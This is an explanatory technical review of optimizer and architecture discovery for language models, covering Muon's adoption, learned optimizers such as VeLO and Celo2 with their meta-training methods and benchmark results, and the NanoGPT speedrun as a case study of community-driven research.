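Adam-style methods may still be the most common in pretraining overall, as Khona and colleagues write. Among the leading open-weight models with published recipes, however, Muon is now the more common choice for the main weight matrices, with AdamW used for the remaining parameters.

Muon's spread also shows that developers will replace AdamW when they see enough benefit, even if the switch is inconvenient. Large training systems usually split each weight matrix across several chips. That suits AdamW, which handles every weight separately, but Muon needs the whole matrix, so Nvidia had to write a new distributed optimizer that assigns entire layers to chips. Lion needed no such work but did not spread in the same way, so habit alone cannot explain why optimizers found by search are rare in leading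 models.

### How developers set the learning-rate schedule

People still choose the shape of the learning-rate schedule. For the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, DeepSeek raised the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps, held it at 0.00027 for most of the 32 trillion training tokens, and lowered it to a tenth of that along a cosine curve near the end. Khona and colleagues used the same warmup-stable-decay shape, but with a square-root decay. A full cosine schedule, like Kimi K3's, requires developers to fix the length of the run in advance. With a long constant phase, they can decide later when to begin the decay.

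The batch size often follows a schedule too. Khona and colleagues began some runs with 2 million tokens per batch and doubled the batch at intervals, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples divides the variance of the gradient by $B$, so the random part of a plain gradient step has a variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$. To keep this variance constant, a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate. Developers usually find the peak learning rate by tuning small models and extrapolating with a fitted formula, as Wen and colleagues did. This automates the choice of the rate, but people still write the rule that uses it.

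Schedule-Free AdamW, the AlgoPerf winner, removes the learning rate's decay phase. After a warmup, it keeps the learning rate constant and uses a running average of the weights as the finished model. Averaging smooths out the noise that a falling learning rate would otherwise reduce. The optimizer computes gradients at a point between this average and the latest weights.

The method has had trouble with the large batches common in language-model training, according to *AMUSE* (2026), which adapts it to Muon. Combining the two directly did not help, as a model with 720 million weights averaged 45.0% on seven language tasks, compared with 45.3% for ordinary Muon. *AMUSE*'s modified version reached a lower perplexity than Muon in models of up to 1.3 billion weights. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, which are more than a hundred times larger, still use schedules that people set before or during the run.

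## VeLO and later learned optimizers

In 2016, Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the optimizer's formula with a small neural network and trained it to train other networks. According to Metz and colleagues, researchers had tried simple versions in the 1990s, but the 2016 work revived the idea for deep learning. Metz and colleagues greatly scaled up the approach in 2022 with their own optimizer, VeLO, but it still performed poorly on models above about 500 million weights. Since 2024, researchers in Montreal have reduced meta-training to a few GPU-hours and used the resulting optimizers to train language models of up to 1.3 billion weights. They did this partly by going back to hand-written rules for several of the optimizer's tasks.

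### How meta-training works

A learned optimizer usually applies the same small network separately to each weight of the model it trains, so it can be meta-trained on tiny models and then used on large ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one step to the next. Many later designs instead use a plain feed-forward network and compute the memory with hand-written formulas.

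One such optimizer takes 39 inputs per weight, according to its model card on Hugging Face. They include the weight, its gradient, running averages of past gradients, and eleven measures of how many steps have passed. One type of input is $m/\sqrt{v}$, which is essentially AdamW's update direction, so the network only has to improve on AdamW's rule rather than discover it.

The network outputs two numbers for each weight, $d$ and $m$ (here a magnitude, not an average), and the weight changes by

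$$\Delta\theta = -\lambda_1\, d\; e^{\lambda_2 m}$$

The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are usually 0.001, which keeps the first steps small. Meta-training then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task, which consists of a dataset, a network and random starting weights.
2. Train that network for $T$ steps with the current optimizer, whose own weights are $\varphi$.
3. Compute the meta-loss, which is either the average training loss over the run or the loss at its end.
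4. Change $\varphi$ slightly to lower the meta-loss.

Metz and colleagues found that using the final loss as the meta-loss gave lower final losses than using the average loss. But the loss could then stay flat or even rise in the middle of a run, which would alarm anyone monitoring it.

### Why gradients explode, and what replaces them

The fourth step needs the gradient of the meta-loss with respect to $\varphi$. Andrychowicz and colleagues computed it by backpropagating through the training run. Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, give a formula for this gradient that shows the difficulty. For the loss at step $T$ it is, in simplified notation,

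$$\frac{dL_T}{d\varphi} = g_T^{\top} \sum_{k=1}^{T} J_T\, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{k+1}\, D_k$$

Here $g_T$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's final weights, and $D_k$ is the direct effect of $\varphi$ on the weights at step $k$. Each factor $J_i$ is a matrix that measures how much a small change in the weights grows or shrinks over step $i$. These factors compound over a long run. If each step enlarges a change by 1%, the change is about 440 million times as large after 2,000 steps. If each step shrinks it by 1%, about two billionths of it remains. The gradient is therefore either enormous or close to zero, and it doesn't help to improve $\varphi$ in either case.

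Evolution strategies (ES) avoid the product altogether. The program adds random noise $\epsilon$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to the optimizer's weights, and subtracts the same noise in a second copy. It trains a model with each copy and compares the meta-losses. With $P$ such pairs, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \epsilon^{(i)}\Big[L(\varphi+\epsilon^{(i)}) - L(\varphi-\epsilon^{(i)})\Big]$$

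Suppose $\varphi$ is a single number, $\sigma$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.01, and the two runs end with losses of 2.31 and 2.29. The estimate is $0.01 \times 0.02 / 0.0002 = 1$, so lowering $\varphi$ should lower the loss. Because the method only compares losses, it doesn't need to backpropagate through thousands of steps. Averaging over the noise also smooths the meta-loss, which otherwise changes sharply when $\varphi$ changes slightly.

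The drawback is that each estimate requires complete training runs. Splitting a run into segments of, say, 50 steps and updating $\varphi$ after each one avoids this but biases the estimate. A large early step might lower the loss in the first segment but lead to a higher loss in the fifth, and a comparison within the first segment would measure only the improvement.

Persistent evolution strategies (PES), which Paul Vicol and colleagues introduced in 2021, remove the bias. The two copies keep their separate models from one segment to the next, and the program adds up all the noise it has used since the run began. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, write the estimate for segment $k$ as

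$$\hat g_k = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2 P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \xi_k^{(i)} \sum_{n}\Big[L_n(\varphi+\epsilon^{(i,k)}) - L_n(\varphi-\epsilon^{(i,k)})\Big], \qquad \xi_k^{(i)} = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\epsilon^{(i,j)}$$

where $n$ runs over the steps in the segment. The loss difference in the fifth segment now multiplies the noise from all five, so the estimate includes the delayed harm from the first. A 2,000-step run in segments of 50 gives 40 updates instead of one.

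### VeLO's design and claims

VeLO runs an LSTM with 512 hidden units for each weight matrix or bias vector in the model. The LSTM receives summary statistics, such as the mean and variance of the weights, along with the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. It then sets the parameters of a tiny network, with two hidden layers of four units, that updates the individual weights. A large model has billions of weights but only hundreds or thousands of matrices, so the LSTM adds little to the running time even though it holds most of the optimizer's capacity.

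Metz and colleagues generated the meta-training tasks at random. For each task, they combined a dataset with a type of network, such as a convolutional network, a Transformer, an autoencoder or another learned optimizer, and chose the network's widths, depths and activation functions at random. They varied the tasks further by rescaling weights, delaying gradients or lowering numerical precision. They sampled short tasks more often than long ones, and increased both model size and run length during meta-training.

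VeLO's meta-training used full-length runs and ordinary ES instead of PES, because this made it simple to optimize for the final loss. It ran on 1,000 to 4,000 TPU chips around the world for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky put this at about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3 (*Celo2*, 2026).

The main test was VeLOdrome, a set of 83 tasks that each take less than an hour on one chip. VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all of them, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 NAdamW runs with different settings. Metz and colleagues also tested VeLO on six larger tasks from MLCommons, the organizer of AlgoPerf, and it matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on five of them.

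If VeLO made every run four times as fast, it would save as much compute as its meta-training used once it had been applied to runs that would otherwise take about 5,300 TPU-months. That is a small amount for large laboratories, so the meta-training could have been worthwhile if the speed-up had carried over to their models.

Metz and colleagues reported that VeLO's speed-up did not carry over to much larger models. VeLO fell behind tuned Adam on an image Transformer with 650 million weights. With VeLO, a language model with 8 billion weights trained unstably and did worse than with untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO used batches four times as large. Few meta-training tasks had used models with even 25 million weights. VeLO's performance also declined as runs approached 200,000 steps, the longest in meta-training.

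VeLO also had trouble extending a finished run, because it was designed for runs of a fixed length that start from random weights. It was tested with two reinforcement learning methods, and with one of them a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still. Even a language model with 100 million weights often diverged until the team added a small weight decay by hand. Metz and colleagues still expected learned algorithms to replace every hand-designed part of the training process as compute grew.

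### The MLCommons test

Rezk and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four MLCommons workloads: classifying ImageNet photographs, reconstructing MRI scans, predicting ad clicks, and predicting molecular properties. They compared it with five hand-designed optimizers at default settings, measuring both the time to reach a target and the loss after a fixed budget.

VeLO requires the user to specify the length of the run, despite the claim that it has no settings to tune. This value affects whether it reaches its training target. Given the full length, VeLO reached the target on the molecule task in 13,215 seconds but missed the target on click prediction. Given 75% of the length, it reached the click-prediction target in 6,088 seconds but missed the molecule target. AdamW with an ordinary cosine schedule also needs the run length, so this setting doesn't make VeLO harder to use than AdamW.

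The second claim was that VeLO finds better solutions. After the same number of steps, it had the lowest training loss only on molecules, with 0.0153 against Adam's 0.0165. On ImageNet its training loss was 0.105, more than twice Adam's 0.047. VeLO's validation loss was the lowest on ImageNet and the highest on molecules.

The third claim was faster training. The table gives Rezk and colleagues' scores for reaching targets within a time limit. A score of 1 means the optimizer was fastest on every workload.

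| Optimizer | Training targets | Validation targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| NAdam | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Gradient descent with momentum (two versions) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VeLO, told the full length | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VeLO, told 75% of the length | 0.16 | 0.74 |

Adam was clearly faster than VeLO on training loss, which VeLO was meant to minimize. VeLO had the best scores on validation targets, reaching three of the four within the time limit, while NAdamW reached two and Adam one. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of these models overfit, so an optimizer that lowers the training loss less thoroughly gains an accidental advantage, similar to the effect of early stopping. That is plausible, but most users care about validation results, so "not faster" is too harsh a summary. When the optimizers were given equal numbers of steps instead of equal time,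 the full-length VeLO scored 0.39 on validation targets and Adam scored 0.50.

The test covers only four workloads, none of them a language model. It still shows that VeLO's large gains on VeLOdrome shrink or vanish on bigger tasks that are less like its meta-training tasks, and a general-purpose optimizer has to do well on such tasks.

### What learned optimizers learn

Meta-training tends to produce techniques that people already use. In 2020, Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues analyzed several trained learned optimizers and found momentum, gradient clipping (a cap on unusually large gradients) and learning-rate schedules. VeLO's steps grow quickly at the start of a run and shrink gradually towards the end, although nobody programmed a warmup or a decay. When Metz and colleagues varied the run length from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply at the end of each run.

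Within one model, VeLO's step sizes for different weight matrices and biases could differ by up to a factor of a million, far more than with any hand-designed optimizer in the comparison. It is unclear how much this helps.

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Celo*, could separate the two parts because their optimizer has a learned update rule and a learned schedule. They scored each version on 17 small tasks by dividing tuned Adam's final loss by the version's own, so a score above 1 beats Adam. The learned rule without a schedule scored 0.99, about the same as tuned Adam. Adam's rule with a learned schedule scored 1.06, and the two learned parts together scored 1.20. The learned schedules had a familiar shape, with a warmup followed by repeated rises and cosine-like declines.

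### µP and wider networks

VeLO's trouble with large models resembles an older problem with hand-designed optimizers. The best learning rate for a narrow network, one with few units per layer, is usually wrong for a wide one. In *Train Small, Generalize Large*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2024) pointed out that meta-training a learned optimizer on narrow networks in effect tunes its settings to those networks. They adopted the maximal update parametrization (µP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu had developed to solve this problem for hand-designed optimizers.

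A weight update that slightly adjusts a narrow network can destabilize a wide one. A unit in a hidden layer adds up $n$ inputs, each multiplied by a weight. With random starting weights, these terms partly cancel, so their sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The changes from an update don't cancel in the same way, because the gradient pushes each weight in a direction that matches its input. If every input has size 1 and every weight moves by 0.001 in the matching direction, the unit's total changes by 0.128 at a width of 128, and by 8.2 at a width of 8,192.

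µP keeps such changes the same at every width, using three rules:

- Weights in the input and hidden layers start with variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer.
- Weights in the output layer start with variance 1, and the network divides that layer's output by $n$.
- The optimizer divides its updates to hidden layers by $n$.

In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) derived these rules for VeLO's architecture and for a simpler learned optimizer. They meta-trained the simpler one for 100 GPU-hours on image classifiers with widths of 128, 512 and 1,024, training each classifier for 1,000 steps. They then used it to train networks up to 8,192 units wide, including Transformers for images and text, for 5,000 steps.

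On the widest version of each of five tasks, the µP version of the simple optimizer had an average rank of 1.6 among six optimizers. The µP version of VeLO's architecture had 2.0, Adam with µP 2.6, and AdamW 3.8. The two learned optimizers without µP came last, with 5.2 and 5.8, and often diverged. µP also helped on networks with 16 layers instead of three and in runs of 25,000 steps, although the theory covers neither.

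AdamW was at a disadvantage here because Thérien and colleagues had tuned it at a width of 1,024 and kept those settings for wider networks. Adam with µP is a fairer comparison, and the gap is smaller. All of these results are for training loss, and ranks do not measure how large the differences were. Thérien (2024), an earlier workshop version of *µLO*, reported that the µP optimizers could often match or beat the released VeLO on wide models after less than 250 GPU-hours of meta-training. The human-derived µP rule therefore improved performance on wide models more than the thousands of TPU-months spent on VeLO.

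### Celo and Celo2

Celo reduced meta-training further, to 24 hours on one graphics chip. The tasks were four image datasets shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, each with a network of one 32-unit hidden layer. To get more variety from so few tasks, Moudgil and colleagues used task augmentation. They drew a random number $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000, divided the starting weights by it, and multiplied the weights by it whenever the network ran. This kept the network's initial output the same but made its weights $\tau$ times smaller and its gradients $\tau$ times larger, so the optimizer had to cope with many scales. Task augmentation raised Celo's score from 1.07 to 1.20.

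Learning the update rule first and the schedule afterwards mattered even more. When Moudgil and colleagues trained both at once, the score was only 0.89 because the optimizer overfitted the four tasks. Celo also beat a version of VeLO's architecture that was smaller than the released optimizer and meta-trained on the same four tasks. The test tasks were also tiny, with language models that had hidden sizes of 20 to 256, and every run lasted 2,000 steps.

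Celo failed on large models, which Moudgil and colleagues attributed to its learned schedule. Celo2 therefore learns only the update rule. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on the same kind of 8-by-8 images, with PES in segments of 50 steps. Its network has eight units per hidden layer and outputs only $d$, because also predicting a magnitude made results worse.

Celo2 divides each update by its root-mean-square size, so the learned network determines only the direction of a step and the learning rate determines its length. On a language model with 30 million weights, this normalization lowered the validation loss from 3.961 to 3.812. Leaving out task augmentation raised the loss to 4.417.

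Moudgil and colleagues tested Celo2 on language models with 30 million, 124 million and 1.3 billion weights, the largest of which is about a million times the size of the meta-training networks. Celo2 reached a lower loss than AdamW and VeLO. On an image Transformer trained for 50,000 steps, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It also matched AdamW at learning Atari games, where VeLO stalled.

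Several parts of Celo2 are the work of people, as the table shows.

| Part of the optimizer | VeLO | Celo | Celo2-base | Celo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to weight matrices | Learned | Learned | Learned | Learned, then Newton–Schulz |
| Updates to biases and normalization weights | Learned | Learned | Learned | AdamW |
| Step size | Learned | Learned | Tuned by people | Tuned by people |
| Schedule | Learned | Learned | Hand-designed | Hand-designed |

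In the large tests, people chose the best of seven learning rates and used a cosine schedule with a linear warmup. On language models, AdamW also handles the embeddings and the output layer. Newton–Schulz, the orthogonalization step from Muon, removes still more of what the network learned, because it keeps only the directions in the learned matrix.

### ELO and the gradient-history optimizer

Huang and colleagues improved the meta-training of Celo2 with a method called ELO. They noticed that meta-training spends too much time on the early part of runs, because every run starts from random weights. ELO stores the model at the point in a run where its loss was lowest. It starts 80% of later runs from one of these stored models, so the optimizer is trained more on the later steps, where failures tend to occur.

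Resuming so often made meta-training unstable, so Huang and colleagues stabilized it by using Muon as a teacher. At first the learned optimizer only imitates Muon, with a weight of 0.7 on matching the direction of its updates and 0.3 on matching their size. Training then gradually shifts to lowering the task's own loss, so that the learned optimizer can improve on Muon. The whole process takes less than seven GPU-hours.

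With ELO, Celo2 reached a lower validation loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on about 10 billion tokens, the ELO version beat ordinary Celo2 and AdamW but lost to Muon. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed optimizers do, and think µP and larger-scale meta-training could help.

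On ImageNet, the ELO version of Celo2 trained an image Transformer to 76.4% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for ordinary Celo2 and 74.0% for AdamW. For ResNet-50, the figures were 76.1%, 75.8% and 75.8%. The learned optimizers overfitted with the data augmentation settings that suited AdamW, and needed stronger augmentation to reach these accuracies. A developer who switched optimizers without changing the augmentation would have seen worse results.

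Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, took a different approach in October 2026. Their optimizer stores averages of past gradients over separate stretches of time, each up to twice as long as the one before. A network with about 37,000 parameters then decides how much each average should count. If $S_h$ is the average for stretch $h$ and $\alpha_h$ its coefficient, the update is

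$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

Up to 256 weights share the same coefficients, so the network makes far fewer predictions than one that handles each weight separately. Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours.

Across 12 small tasks, the new optimizer improved on default Adam by an average of 5.3%, although Adam still handled the embeddings and output layer of the language models. VeLO improved on default Adam by 4.5%, and plain gradient descent with momentum, tuned for each task, improved on it by 3.7%. Tuned AdamW beat the new optimizer on the image Transformer, with 33.5% accuracy against 31.2%. On BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, the new optimizer and Adam tied at a loss of 7.41. The tie is little evidence of how they compare, because a version of BERT 25 times smaller had reached 3.46, so probably neither large run trained properly.

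Celo2 performed 6% worse than default Adam in the same comparison. Choi and colleagues used its recommended configuration and apparently did not tune the step size for each task. VeLO, which sets its own step size, did much better on these small models. This suggests that much of Celo2's performance depends on manual tuning.

### A learned optimizer or a hybrid

Celo2's results at 1.3 billion weights could count as the first real success for learned optimizers on language models of useful size. The case for this reading is that AdamW also comes with a hand-set learning rate and schedule, so it is fair to give a learned rule the same help. Celo2-base, which uses the learned rule for every weight and no orthogonalization, trained stably on a language model with 124 million weights. Orthogonalization helped more when Celo2 used it during meta-training than when Moudgil and colleagues added it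 afterwards, so the network had learned to work with it. ELO also raised a simple per-weight optimizer, with no Newton–Schulz step, from 32.1% to 75.2% on the image Transformer, ahead of AdamW's 74.0%. (On ResNet-50, it stayed behind AdamW, with 74.1% against 75.8%.)

Celo2 can also be read as mostly Muon, with a learned replacement for one part. An experiment by Moudgil and colleagues tests this directly by giving both optimizers the same orthogonalization, the same scaling and the same Adam-style rule for the remaining weights. They then differ only in the matrix that goes into Newton–Schulz, which is the momentum in Muon and the network's output in Celo2. On the 124-million-weight model, Muon's final loss was 3.3564 and Celo2's was 3.3559. In their careful comparison of optimizers, Wen and colleagues ignored differences below 0.003, which is six times the gap here.

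The second reading fits the evidence better. Celo2 uses both learning and orthogonalization, while AdamW uses neither. Muon uses orthogonalization without learning, and there is no visible difference between it and Celo2 at 124 million weights. ELO's lead over Muon at the two smaller sizes is the best sign that learning can help, but Muon was ELO's teacher, and the lead was gone at 1.3 billion weights.

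These results also indicate that poor transfer to larger models is a more persistent obstacle to the spread of learned optimizers than the compute needed for meta-training. In 2022, compute looked like the main obstacle. By 2026, meta-training took only a few GPU-hours, less than many teams spend on tuning a single model, but the hand-designed optimizer still performed better at the largest size tested.

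### Barriers to practical use

Memory is one practical obstacle. Including the weight itself, Adam needs about three numbers per weight and Celo2 about five, because Celo2 keeps three running averages of the gradient instead of one. At full precision, the difference is roughly 8 GB for every billion weights. Muon needs less memory than either. The gradient-history optimizer could need far more, because covering a run of 250,000 steps takes 18 stored averages per weight if each stretch of gradient history is twice as long as the last.

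Speed is less of a problem than it was. Rezk and colleagues found that a training step with VeLO took 39% longer than with NAdamW on click prediction and about 18% longer than with a simple momentum method on ImageNet, with almost no difference on molecules. Celo2-base runs as fast as Adam. The full Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long, mainly because of Newton–Schulz. Better code might reduce this, since Jordan and colleagues measured an overhead of less than 3% for Muon, which also uses Newton–Schulz.

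Software has also held learned optimizers back. VeLO and Celo2 both use JAX, Google's machine-learning library, while many developers work in PyTorch. PyLO, a library that the Montreal researchers released in 2025, brings learned optimizers to PyTorch and includes custom code to run the per-weight network quickly on graphics chips. It also lets developers combine a learned optimizer with ordinary schedules and weight decay, as Celo2 does. With PyLO, trying a learned optimizer takes little more effort than trying Lion, but large training systems that split each matrix across many chips would still need extra work.

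Trust is probably the hardest barrier. A developer using Celo2 to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V4 would have to rely on a network that was itself trained only on thumbnail images. DeepSeek-V4 has more than a thousand times as many weights as the largest model trained with Celo2. Moudgil and colleagues also ran their language-model tests at full precision, whereas large training runs use lower precision to save memory and time.

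If such a run went wrong, the cause might be hard to find. When attention scores grew too large while Moonshot was training Kimi K2 with Muon, the company could work out which quantity to limit. The VeLO team made a similar repair when it traced its language model's divergence to growing activations and added weight decay. But that fix came from outside the learned network, whose behaviour nobody could edit directly.

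## The research community as an architecture search

Le estimated that an algorithm might need ten to a hundred times as many trials as a single expert. But automated searches have had to compete with thousands of researchers, who propose changes, copy each other's successes, drop what fails and retest the rest on larger models. The research community can therefore be seen as a very large architecture search, and an automated search with 20,000 candidates is small by comparison.

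When researchers describe their own community as an architecture search, it is usually as a joke. They call manual design "graduate student descent", a pun on gradient descent. Keller Jordan, who devised Muon, runs a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, which *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) describes as a collaborative and competitive search for the fastest way to train a small language model. Jordan also quotes the computer scientist Ben Recht, who wrote that artificial intelligence "advances by inventing games and gloating to goad others to play". The contest keeps a public record of every change that set a new best time, so it offers a rare chance to measure how such a search works.

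### Proposal, evaluation and selection

Researchers often get ideas for changes by studying trained models. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), by a hobbyist who works outside AI, describes one such change. Several attention heads in a Transformer often do little except look at the previous token, which is a wasteful use of attention, so the hobbyist let each token take in a little of the one before it directly, about 7% on average. Primer's search had found a similar change, the short convolutions in its attention layers.

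Researchers first test these ideas on small models, as automated searches do, and then retest the best ones on progressively larger models. Jordan worked out several details of Muon in a contest on CIFAR-10 and then used it in the speedrun, on a model with 124 million weights. In October 2024 he scaled the speedrun's whole recipe up to 1.5 billion weights. The resulting model matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for an earlier replication. Moonshot AI later used Muon to train a model with a trillion weights, about 8,000 times as many as the speedrun's model. Chen and colleagues ran a similar series of tests for Lion, but their largest tasks were 100 times the size of the small proxy task.

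Many of the speedrun's other ideas have moved up at least one stage. Andrej Karpathy, whose replication of GPT-2 set the contest's target, also maintains nanochat, a project that accepts only changes that work at several model depths. In a post reproduced in Willison (2026), Karpathy says many of nanochat's recent improvements came from the speedrun. With them, training a model that scores above the original GPT-2 takes about three hours and costs $73. OpenAI's 2019 training run cost roughly $43,000, though cheaper hardware accounts for part of the difference.

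### Where the analogy breaks

Researchers keep poor records of their failures, so different groups probably repeat many of the same ones. If nobody publishes a failed experiment, researchers in other laboratories don't know to skip it, whereas the software that found Lion could skip programs it had already tested.

Published comparisons are also biased toward new methods. An automated search usually evaluates all its candidates the same way, while researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the baseline and to publish when it performs better. This helps explain why most of the changes that Narang and colleagues retested did not improve their Transformer. The community corrects these errors only later, when developers try an idea themselves.

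Researchers who follow fashion propose a narrower range of ideas. The hobbyist warns in the post that people who read a paper, apply it and repeat will keep looking where others have already looked. Developers also sometimes copy a setting instead of testing it, as when they reuse one RandAugment strength for networks of many sizes.

The research community can change its search space while it is searching, which DARTS and similar programs cannot do. When PyTorch added FlexAttention, a tool for writing efficient attention patterns, a speedrun contributor used it to replace attention over 1,024 tokens with attention over sequences of 64,000 tokens, and the record fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes.

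### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants have to train a language model on eight H100 chips until its average loss is at most 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Jordan defines the target as a probability. The model must give the first 10,485,760 tokens of the held-out text a probability of at least

$$e^{-3.28 \times 10{,}485{,}760}$$

which amounts to a typical probability of $e^{-3.28}$, or about 1 in 27, for each token. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but not the stream of training or test tokens. In January 2025, one entry finished in 2.77 minutes when the record was 2.99, but it did not count because it used a different way of splitting text into tokens. Results also vary between runs, so contestants must submit enough of them to show at the 1% significance level that the average loss meets the target.

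In May 2024, Karpathy's baseline took 45 minutes to train on 10 billion tokens. Tuning the learning rate and adding rotary position encoding cut the time to 31.4 minutes, and Muon cut it to 24.9. By early 2025, training took about three minutes and only 0.73 billion tokens. Most of the gain came from doing less arithmetic. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) estimates that faster code and better use of the chips sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, and changes to the architecture contributed the most.

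The gains were only slightly larger for the model with 124 million weights than for the one with 1.5 billion. Gundlach cautions that contestants have partly tailored their changes to the benchmark, and Jordan agrees that some methods, such as capping the model's output scores, are unlikely to help at larger scales.

A recent record makes the risk of tailoring clearer. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, about 400 times as fast as Karpathy's baseline. The chips' host computers had been mostly idle, so Brunborg used them to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence in 37 billion tokens of training text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This idea improved the time by a larger factor than all the other records since January 2025 combined. It probably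 helps so much because the model itself trains on very little text. A leading model trains on trillions of tokens and should already have learned many of those continuations.

### What the 77 records consist of

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records in the speedrun and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, published in April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, classified these records. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help judge how deep each idea was and where it came from.

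Shallow ideas include tuning a setting or upgrading a library. Moderate ideas, such as changing the batch size in stages, take some expertise to adapt. Deep ideas are new or apply something from another field in an unexpected way. Breakthroughs are new research that others adopt widely. METR also calls an idea imported if the contributor took it directly from a paper or library, adapted if it needed significant changes, and invented if it originated in the speedrun.

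The speed-ups multiply, so the table gives each group's share of the total on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of speed counts equally. The factor for deep ideas is the total divided by METR's figure for the shallower ones.

| Group of ideas | Speed-up | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| *By depth* | | |
| Shallow or moderate | 21× | 89% |
| Deep or breakthrough | 1.5× | 11% |
| *By origin* | | |
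| Imported | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0× | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | 14% |

METR's labels describe how much the contributor had to add, and a shallow contribution can depend on deep work by somebody else. Switching to FlexAttention was simple, for example, but the library is sophisticated. The first two rows therefore don't show that the contest mostly needed patience. The imported ideas also include squared ReLU, which Primer's search had found, so part of the speedrun's progress came from an automated search.

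Most of the first 20 records applied known techniques to an old-fashioned baseline, where large gains were still easy to get, and only one, Muon, was an invention. A third of the 57 later records were inventions, but by then much less time was left to save. Muon's introduction gave a factor of 1.26, so all the other inventions together gave only about 1.27. One of them, an embedding that looks up pairs of neighbouring tokens in a table, reduced the time by about 5%.

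An idea's speedup factor in the speedrun is also a poor guide to its value elsewhere. Muon's speedup was smaller than FlexAttention's, yet Muon changed how several companies train their largest models.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person. Each agent was a specialized research system:

- Hiverge improved the way the chips share work and the gates on skip connections.
- Locus merged several steps of the loss calculation into one piece of low-level code.
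- Aster improved how such code reads and writes memory.
- Station raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter sequences. It also discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, an error that people had missed for months.

By the times Brunborg lists, these four records together shortened the run by just under 4%. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate and as imported or adapted, but found them similar to other recent records. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Nobody has published how closely people guided the agents, how much computation the agents used or how many attempts failed. METR (2026) noted more generally in July that reports of AI contributions to such problems favour successes and are therefore hard to generalize from.

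### Who found the parts of a 2026 language model

The same kind of accounting is possible for models that companies release. The table lists the main parts found in open-weight language models in 2026. No model uses all of them, because some are alternatives to one another.

| Part | Purpose | Origin | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip connections | Add a layer's input to its output | He and colleagues, 2015 | People |
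| RMSNorm | Keeps activations at a steady scale | Zhang and Sennrich, 2019 | People |
| Rotary encoding | Marks word order by rotating queries and keys | Su and colleagues, 2021 | People |
| SwiGLU | Gated feed-forward layer | Gate from Dauphin and colleagues, 2016; this version from Shazeer, 2020 | People, though a search also found Swish |
| Squared ReLU | Simpler alternative to SwiGLU | Primer, 2021 | Search |
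| Query-key normalization | Limits the size of attention scores | Henry and colleagues, 2020 | People |
| Grouped-query attention | Lets several heads share keys and values | Ainslie and colleagues, 2023, extending Shazeer's method of 2019 | People |
| Latent attention | Compresses the cached keys and values | DeepSeek, 2024 | People |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only a few specialist sub-networks for each token | Jacobs and colleagues, 1991; sparse version from Shazeer and colleagues, 2017 | People |
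| Linear attention | Replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary | Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2020 | People |
| Gated DeltaNet | Linear attention that can overwrite and forget stored details | Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024 | People |
| Order of layers in hybrids | Decides where to keep full attention | Varies by developer | People in Nemotron-H, search in LFM2 and Jet-Nemotron |

Squared ReLU is the only operation in the table that a search found first, and SwiGLU is more common in leading models. Searches have been better at arranging layers than at finding new operations.

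The table fits the distributed-search argument in one respect. The parts come from many groups over more than 30 years, and most improve on an earlier proposal by someone else, so no single laboratory had to find the whole design.

In another respect, the comparison to an architecture search fits badly. Noam Shazeer helped design the Transformer and introduced SwiGLU, multi-query attention (the forerunner of grouped-query attention) and, with colleagues, the sparse mixture of experts. Thousands of researchers proposed changes in those years, and very few had even one adopted this widely. If the community's advantage came only from the number of trials, successes would probably be spread more evenly. Some people are apparently much better than others at choosing what to try, although a position at Google, with its computers and colleagues, must have helped too.

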